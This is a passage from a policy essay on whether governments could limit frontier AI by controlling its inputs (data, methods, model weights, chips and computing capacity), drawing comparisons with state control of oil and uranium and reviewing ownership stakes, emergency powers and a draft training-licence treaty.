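**Data generated by models** is a partial substitute for both. A developer can have a model write thousands of solutions to a maths problem, keep those that a computer verifies as correct, and train on them. This works well for mathematics and code, but less well for subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation is trained mainly on unfiltered text from the previous one. The supply of generated data depends on how many chips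 a developer has, so limiting chips would also limit this data.

**Government records** are the one large stock that states already hold.

### What copyright has restricted

Copyright owners have had more success in challenging how developers get their data than in stopping them from training on it.

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought and scanned was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. The company settled that September for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement did not stop the company from growing, and in the same month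 it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, reluctantly decided a similar case in Meta's favour. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books, but the authors suing Meta had presented hardly any evidence of this. In an earlier Delaware case, a judge ruled against Ross, a company that used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

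European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, since its weights did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because they could reproduce them almost word for word. Getty had dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that any of the training happened in Britain. A developer can choose where to train, and Japan's copyright law, for example, allows most training without permission.

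The strictest results have come from the music industry. When Suno, which makes a music generator, settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Copyright can therefore take a model off the market. But music is unusual because three companies own most of the valuable recordings, and Warner wanted to license its catalogue to Suno on better terms. Text has far more owners, and even a court that agreed with all of them would be setting a price for training without limiting how much of it developers could do.

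### Data rights in China and the records governments hold

China has tried to create something like property rights in data. In 2020 it named data a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In a policy document of December 2022, it set aside the question of who owns data and proposed three separate rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. For example, one company can hold hospital billing data while another has the right to analyse it. Since 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets.

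This could in principle give officials a say over who uses which data. But China created these rights to get more data used, much as governments took control of oil to get it produced.

States also control data at their borders. Yew and colleagues trace the idea to a 2010 Chinese white paper on the internet, after which several countries demanded that companies process residents' data locally. These rules determine where a company keeps its data but don't reduce the amount of data, and a company with a data centre in the country can still train on it.

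Governments have much stronger control over their own records, including tax returns, hospital files and detailed maps, which outsiders cannot use without permission. In Finland, a public authority called Findata issues permits to use health records, and researchers normally analyse the data on a secure system and take away only anonymous results. China similarly tries to keep raw records on government systems when it authorises companies to develop public data. These restrictions matter because anyone allowed to download a file can keep copying it indefinitely.

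Government records therefore have several of the features that make oil easy to license. Developers need the state's permission before they can use the records, the records can stay in one place, and there is only one set of Finnish hospital files, for example. But frontier developers built their models without these records, so refusing access would hold back some medical AI and have little effect on general-purpose models. Governments have also given away much of their best data. American federal publications have no copyright in the United States, and satellite images and weather records are free to download.

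A government also has a weaker claim to these records than to oil, because the information is about people, who may object to its use even if officials approve. Yew and colleagues note that since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own and control data about themselves, against the federal government as well as companies.

### Published methods

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Google could not have taken the transformer back, and governments cannot recall a published method either.

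Governments can sometimes stop publication. Under a 1951 law, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Several thousand such orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation. The law applies only to people who seek a patent, and AI developers usually publish their methods or keep them secret instead.

In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later because other publications had printed similar information. An AI method would be harder to suppress, since far more people have the equipment to use it.

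Companies protect unpublished methods as trade secrets, and the state can prosecute anyone who steals the documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. It is much harder to stop people from using what they remember. Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. He could bring a good sense of which ideas work without taking any files. California, where many of the leading companies are based, also does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

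### Released weights and the gap to closed models

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast home internet connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not get them back.

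Many companies now deliberately publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between the two. He took each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests, and looked for the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

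On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

These figures depend on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

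The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

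Even a ten-month gap between closed and open-weight models is short for a government planning to limit what developers release. If the United States stopped its closed developers from releasing anything better than today's models, and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, anyone could download a model as good as today's best within a year, and probably sooner.

Governments have considered controlling weights before companies publish them. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required an American licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, evidently because its drafters saw no point in restricting what people could already download. In July 2026 China was considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models, and officials discussed them with Alibaba,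 ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, such limits could widen the gap for everyone else, though they would not affect the models that people outside China already have.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without ever seeing its weights. It works roughly as follows:

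1. The developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It saves the answers, and may discard those that are wrong or badly written.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers to the same questions.
4. It tests the new model, finds where it is weak, and collects more answers on those subjects.

The new model is trained on finished examples, which costs much less than discovering good answers by trial and error. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small Llama model into a passable assistant called Alpaca. It followed instructions well but had far less knowledge than the original. Distillation most easily transfers style and some skills, and the new model still needs enough size and training of its own to match the original on hard problems.

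Closed developers forbid this in their terms of service and block accounts that seem to be doing it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Copyright gives developers little help, because American law protects only work with a human author. A company that sells answers to hundreds of millions of people can't easily stop one of them from saving those answers, though better defences can slow a competitor down, as they reportedly did with Z.ai's latest flagship model.

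Distillation also affects how to read the three-month gap. If open-weight developers owe much of their progress to closed models, a halt to closed development would also slow their progress beyond today's level. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they depend on distillation, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have published enough original methods to suggest that they would keep improving without it.

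### Which of these could carry a limit

The table puts the five questions about oil to each input. "Yes" means that the input resembles oil in that respect.

| Input | State permission needed by default? | Fixed in place? | Easy to see and count? | Few substitutes? | Shrinks if the state approves nothing new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Only to cross some borders | No | Partly | Partly | Over decades |
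| Web text | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Licensed collections | No, the owner's | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Unpublished government records | Yes | Yes, if they stay on state systems | Yes | Only for some uses | No |
| Published methods | No | No | No | No | No |
| Closed weights | No | Only while security holds | By the developer | No, rivals have similar models | No |
| Released weights | No | No | No | No | No |

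Closed weights are the most promising of these inputs for a government that wants to limit frontier AI, because they are the only one that both has a large effect on it and could realistically be withheld. A small number of companies hold the few copies that exist, and each already has a strong commercial reason to guard them. A government would need a new law to control the weights' use or release, and it would have to act before anyone published or stole them.

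#### Whether scarce chips make the rest unnecessary

There is a good argument that a government that limits chips can leave the other inputs alone. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and developers need them to turn data and methods into a model. If chips are scarce enough, it doesn't matter much that a student in any country can read about the transformer architecture.

This argument is strong for training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips, but much weaker for running a model that already exists. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model. A practical system would need somewhat more, but still only a tiny fraction of the chips already sold. A chip limit could restrict how many copies of a released model people run at once, but it could not realistically stop a determined group from running one.

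A limit on chips would therefore make control of researchers and data, which works badly, largely unnecessary. Methods would remain a problem, because the limit would have to tighten as they became more efficient. Closed weights would need more protection than they do now, because a stolen frontier model is worth more when such models are harder to train, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips used to train them.

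## Public ownership: uranium, company shares and state computing capacity

In 1946 Congress made the federal government the owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States. It allowed private ownership again in 1964, but the government still decided who could have the material. No government has gone nearly as far with the inputs to AI. Governments have mostly bought small shares in companies or paid for computers of their own, and neither lets them deny inputs to other developers.

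### Who owned American uranium

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set different rules for each stage between the mine and the bomb:

1. Uranium in the ground stayed with the landowner, except on public land, where the government reserved it for itself.
2. Once a miner had dug it up, nobody could transfer, receive or export more than trivial amounts without a licence from the new Atomic Energy Commission.
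3. Plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel a bomb, belonged to the Commission, whoever had made them. It could lend them to researchers and hospitals, and had to recall them from anyone who ignored its safety standards.
4. Only the Commission could own a plant capable of making enough of this material for a bomb, though private contractors could run the plant.

The licence for mined uranium worked like the federal law against hot oil. Officials could control the ore as soon as anyone tried to move it, so they did not need to own the mine.

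The government paid very little to take ownership of the plutonium and enriched uranium. The Act promised compensation to existing owners, but there were hardly any, because the wartime Manhattan Project had built the plants with public money. As with British oil in 1934, there was hardly any industry to buy out, whereas frontier AI now has a substantial one.

The Act also required the president to decide at least once a year how much bomb material to produce. Presidents could have used this power to limit supply, but they used it to increase production, because the government was both the owner and the main customer and wanted more material. The American stockpile grew from about nine nuclear weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The Commission also guaranteed prices for uranium ore, which set off a prospecting rush in Colorado and Utah.

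#### Private ownership under licence

In 1954 Congress let companies own nuclear reactors, but they still had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 Congress ended the government's automatic ownership of the fuel and phased out leasing to commercial power plants by mid-1973 (U.S. Congress, 1964). President Lyndon Johnson called the old rule "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (Johnson, 1964).

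Companies still needed a licence to own, hold, transfer, import or export the material. The Commission had to refuse one if it thought the licence would harm national security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health. The government therefore kept its power to refuse after giving up ownership, but it lost a cheap way of getting material back. It could recall fuel that it had lent, but it had to pay for any fuel that it requisitioned from a company that owned it.

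The 1946 Act treated knowledge separately from material. It restricted information about making nuclear weapons and fuel, and people who passed this information to a foreign power could face the death penalty. Model weights have features of both, because they produce output like a physical plant but can be copied like a document. A government that took legal ownership of a company's weights would still need secrecy rules and good security to stop copies from spreading.

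### Why the Acheson–Lilienthal report preferred ownership to inspection

In March 1946, the American government published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed that an international body own the world's uranium. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote it for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department. Many of the ideas came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

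The board wanted the new body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the dangerous stages and license the safer ones:

| Activity | The Authority's role |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium and thorium | Owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining |
| Refining and storing the ore | Owns the refineries and stockpiles |
| Making plutonium and enriched uranium | Owns and runs every plant |
| Research reactors and, later, power reactors | Licenses other operators and leases them the fuel |
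| Research with radioactive isotopes | Encourages countries and companies to do it |

The board favored ownership mainly because it would make cheating easier to detect. If every country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where each mine's ore was really going. But if only the Authority could mine, any other mine would be a "red light" as soon as someone spotted it, and nobody would need to prove what its owner intended.

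Ownership would also keep the Authority's staff competent. The board expected an agency that only did inspections to fall behind the science quickly and to have trouble attracting good scientists. An agency that ran its own reactors would know how to recognize a suspicious one. It could also design its plants to be easy to audit, and leave a deposit unmined if its output would be hard to track.

Some AI proposals have a similar structure. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

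The red-light test would work less well for data centres than for uranium mines. A plant that makes plutonium has few innocent uses, but most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. Inspectors who found an undeclared building full of chips would still have to work out what the chips were doing, which is the problem the board wanted to avoid. Factories that make advanced chips are more like uranium mines. There are few of them, and if an international authority owned them all, a new one it did not run would be very suspicious.

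### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violations and wanted to stop countries from using their UN veto to escape them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also wanted nuclear weapons banned before the new controls were set up, while the United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed Security Council approval, which the Soviet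 Union could block. According to the Department of Energy, the plan had no prospect of being adopted by early 1947.

A softer position on the veto might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

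A country that is behind in a technology has good reason to suspect that international ownership will keep it behind. China could raise the same objection to an American plan for AI, and the United States could raise it if China were ahead.

Governments eventually chose inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors and accept international inspectors. The Soviet Union had made a very similar proposal in 1947, a scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The results partly support Lilienthal's board, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

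### Government stakes in AI and chip companies

American politicians who discuss public ownership of AI usually mean shares in AI companies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering an arrangement in which "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and a fund might pay the returns to households. Later that month Trump was still promoting the idea as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

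OpenAI had been discussing something similar with the White House for over a year. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

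A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a much larger share, half of each of the largest AI companies, through a one-time tax payable in stock. The table compares these proposals with stakes that governments have already agreed.

| Company | Government | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | 10% | Acquired in 2025 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | About 1% | Agreed in May 2026 in return for a grant |
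| Cohere | Canada | Up to $1.6 billion | Announced in October 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | 5% | Reported offer, July 2026 |
| Largest AI companies | United States | 50% | Sanders's bill, June 2026 |

The Intel stake explains much of Trump's enthusiasm. The government invested about $10 billion, and eight months later its stake was worth more than $50 billion (Malay Mail, 2026).

The United States has not followed this by taking a stake in a leading AI developer. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the companies, but when asked about taking shares he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled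 Congress.

Canada has gone further by buying a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses. The investment would amount to about 4% of the company at its current valuation of $36 billion. Cohere plans to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031 (Trinh 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*), and Canada bought its stake to help the company grow.

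Foreign governments also own small stakes in the American developers through their investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

### What a shareholder can refuse

A shareholder with 5% of a company can vote at its meetings but usually can't stop it from doing anything. The American government has less say at Intel than a 10% stake would normally give it, because it has no seat on the board and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommends. Intel has another reason to keep its factories, because the government received a warrant that lets it buy more shares at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

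Special rights can give a government influence over a company even when its stake is small. A "golden share" lets its holder veto certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. The United States received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The president can use it to block some plant closures and transfers of production abroad. In China, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got the right to appoint one of its three directors.

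A government could therefore ask an AI developer for a golden share that gave it a veto over large training runs. The company would have to agree or a law would have to compel it, and the veto would apply only to that company. When Norway refuses to license a field, no oil company can drill there, whereas an American veto at OpenAI would leave Google free to train a larger model, perhaps on chips that OpenAI no longer needed.

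#### How close Sanders's bill comes to a veto

Sanders's bill would cover far more of the industry. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, including data centres and computing infrastructure as well as models (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, which would be extremely disruptive for a company like Google.

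A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). He also calls for equal representation on each company's board (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*).

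With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through. Boards don't normally vote on individual training runs, but an evenly split board could refuse to approve the budget for a new data centre or a much larger model, which would be close to an owner's power to refuse. That power would not cover developers abroad or those below the revenue threshold, and a president who wanted faster growth could choose commissioners who agreed.

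#### The treasury's interest in growth

Owning shares in an AI company also makes it more expensive for a government to limit AI. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and a new limit cuts its value by a fifth. A government with a 5% stake loses $10 billion on paper, and one with a 50% stake loses $100 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Oil revenue similarly discourages producer states from limiting extraction.

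The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has an interest in AI profits without owning any shares. A 5% stake might not change its incentives much, although a share price can fall on the day officials announce a limit, while tax revenue responds slowly.

Sanders's bill would spread this interest to voters. His office estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Recipients may not want the commission to do anything that reduces their payments.

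Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government could not regulate AI companies neutrally if it owned part of them, since it also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Leddy reports that DeHaven also rejects the comparison with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, because those governments saved money from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders would have to take the shares from private investors, who would almost certainly sue.

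### Nationalising the developers

Full ownership would let a government decide what a developer trains and releases. In June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, warned other technology executives that the momentum was with people who wanted to nationalise the leading AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for government control in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He predicted the American government would take charge of a national AI project before the end of the decade, because no start-up could safely handle AI far more capable than people. He thought private companies could not protect their model weights from foreign spies. He also trusted a military chain of command, answerable to courts and elections, more than he trusted a chief executive. A single public owner could delay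 a dangerous model without worrying that a domestic competitor would release one first.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes this kind of control. He argues that a government powerful enough to control advanced computing would itself be a serious danger, and that rivals such as China would continue anyway. He also credits America's lead in digital technology to a policy of letting companies innovate without asking permission.

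Thierer's argument about concentrated power is the strongest of these, and it applies even to a government with good intentions, because a later government would inherit the same control. The force of his argument about innovation depends on the aim, since slower progress is a drawback for someone who wants more AI but is the purpose of a supply-side limit.

Nationalisation might not slow progress. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project so that the United States could stay ahead of China. A state that owned a frontier developer would compete with foreign companies and governments, and would have military uses for the models. The American government built thousands of nuclear weapons while it owned every plant that made the material for them.

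The government would also have to compensate the owners, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be worth trillions of dollars. The purchase would not include the researchers, who could resign and join another company.

If the government bought OpenAI and Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX could still train their own models. To limit them too, it would have to buy their AI businesses or ban private development, as Congress banned private plutonium plants in 1946. A ban would limit development more than the purchases would, and a government could pass one without buying anything.

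### Computing capacity that states own or fund

A state can also buy its own chips, but the largest public systems are far smaller than those of private developers. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer used mainly for nuclear weapons research, has more than 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 comparable chips, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The three systems together have about 4% of the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

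Governments are planning larger systems. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would have about a seventh of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of that year, and the department is relying on Nvidia and Oracle to help build it.

Some governments pay for computing capacity they don't own. In 2025 Canada committed up to $240 million to a $725 million Cohere project that would use a new Canadian data centre, according to the Government of Canada (2025). A government can attach conditions to such a grant, but a company that dislikes them can look for other investors.

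#### Gulf state companies

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia are building on a much larger scale. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. OpenAI is to be a major user of the first gigawatt. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, a company that plans to have about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

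Gulf governments have more control over their data-centre tenants than a minority shareholder has over a company. They control the land and much of the electricity, so they could refuse to expand a site or renew a lease. But they need American permission to fill the buildings with advanced chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. If a Gulf state refused a developer, the main effect would be to move the project to another country, and the state would lose part of an industry it is building to reduce its dependence on oil.

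#### Chinese state operators

China's three big telecommunications companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are all state-owned and run large AI data centres. By their own figures, they had a combined AI computing capacity of about 80 exaflops at the end of 2024, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. Local governments have paid for many more centres, some of which have had trouble finding customers. In 2025 officials were working on a national network to sell the spare capacity.

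The developers of China's leading models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private companies that own or rent chips elsewhere. State operators of computing capacity could refuse to serve them, but the government built that capacity for people to use and has other ways of controlling these companies.

A public computing system gives a government control over its own chips but not over private ones. It also adds to the world's computing capacity, whatever the government intends. Similarly, Norway would not reduce the supply of oil by setting up another oil company in response to private drilling.

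#### A publicly owned electricity supplier

Public ownership of electricity supply gives a government control closer to the kind it has over state-owned oil, gas and coal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, supplies most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. Its board must approve new customers that want more than 100 megawatts. In November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for Elon Musk's company xAI, which had built the Colossus data centre in Memphis.

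The board owned an input that xAI needed, so it could have refused to supply it. But xAI had already started running the site on gas turbines while it waited, and it could have continued unless the agency that issues air permits had also refused.

### Emergency powers over private companies

Governments can also direct companies without buying them. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and fill them before its other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically. In 2020 the government used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

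A president could try to use the allocation power to limit private AI. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Advanced AI chips might qualify. The government could then direct a large share of them to its own projects, leaving fewer for OpenAI or Google. The government set a precedent during the Second World War, when it stopped civilian car production in early 1942 so that the factories could make military equipment.

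Using the Act to leave chips idle would be much harder to defend in court, because the law is meant to supply the military and a president would have to argue that national defence required less AI.

The US government has applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers mainly to get information. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Act that required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

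In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its Claude models without restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon was trying to get more use out of a model, so the threat is little evidence of how the Act would work as a limit.

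A president who went further and seized a company would need authority from Congress. In 1952 President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because no law authorised the seizure.

In September 2025 the Netherlands used a 1952 emergency law on the availability of goods to control Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. The state owned none of the company, but the order let the minister block or reverse its decisions, which he wanted to do to keep production and know-how in Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order after seven weeks.

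## Requiring a licence to train frontier AI

A legislature can require AI companies to get permission before they train a large model, as oil companies in Norway must get a licence. It would not have to buy the AI companies, their chips or their models.

The United States, the European Union and China all have rules for AI developers, but none of them requires a licence to train.

### What developers must do under current law

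No American federal law requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The largest of these developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers don't need California's approval for a model, so the state can't refuse it. New York has passed a similar law.

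The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

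China regulates AI services offered to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but officials test the model's answers before accepting it, so in practice the company needs permission to launch. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public.

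| Jurisdiction | Duty to report or register | Power to stop a release | Power to refuse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No |
| China | Yes | Yes, for public services | No |

The power to block a model's release is a weak limit on supply, because a company can still train the model and use it internally to help build the next one.

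### The 2025 draft agreement

A training licence needs a threshold, a way to find the chips, an application process, monitoring and a penalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that specifies most of these. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards such AI, potentially for decades.

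In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a draft treaty that would ban training AI with more than a set amount of compute, based on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The 2025 draft combines a ban on large training runs with a licence for medium-sized ones:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
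| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Ban |
| More than 10^23, when training an existing model further | Ban |

The ban would cover models well below today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. An international body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

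The draft treaty would work as follows:

1. **Register.** Within 120 days, each government finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and makes sure it is in a declared facility. The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and governments update it every 90 days. They also give two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips, and the international body must approve the move.
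2. **Application.** Before a run above 10^22 operations, the international body receives the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations.
3. **Approval.** American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing, so either side can refuse.
4. **Monitoring.** Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matches. The international body can demand copies of the partly trained model, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
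5. **Penalty.** Governments must prevent banned training and punish banned research under their own laws. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch the chips off.

Continuous inspection of private businesses is already normal in some industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

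Private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could keep operating where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips, but the United States and China could jointly cap annual production. Such a cap would limit supply more directly than the licence does, and it resembles the monthly limits that Texas set for its oil wells.

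The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This is its most intrusive part, since it would cover publishing and teaching as well as experiments. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, so limiting compute alone would not stop it from improving.

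### Converting a threshold into chips and days

To find out how long a training run takes, divide the total operations by the number the chips actually perform each second. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second when it uses 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume they reach half their peak speed. For 16 chips:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

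10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

The same 16 chips would need 100 times as long, or two years, to reach 10^24 operations. A small group with unregistered chips could therefore cross the lower threshold in a week but would need great patience to cross the upper one. Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100s | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
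| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

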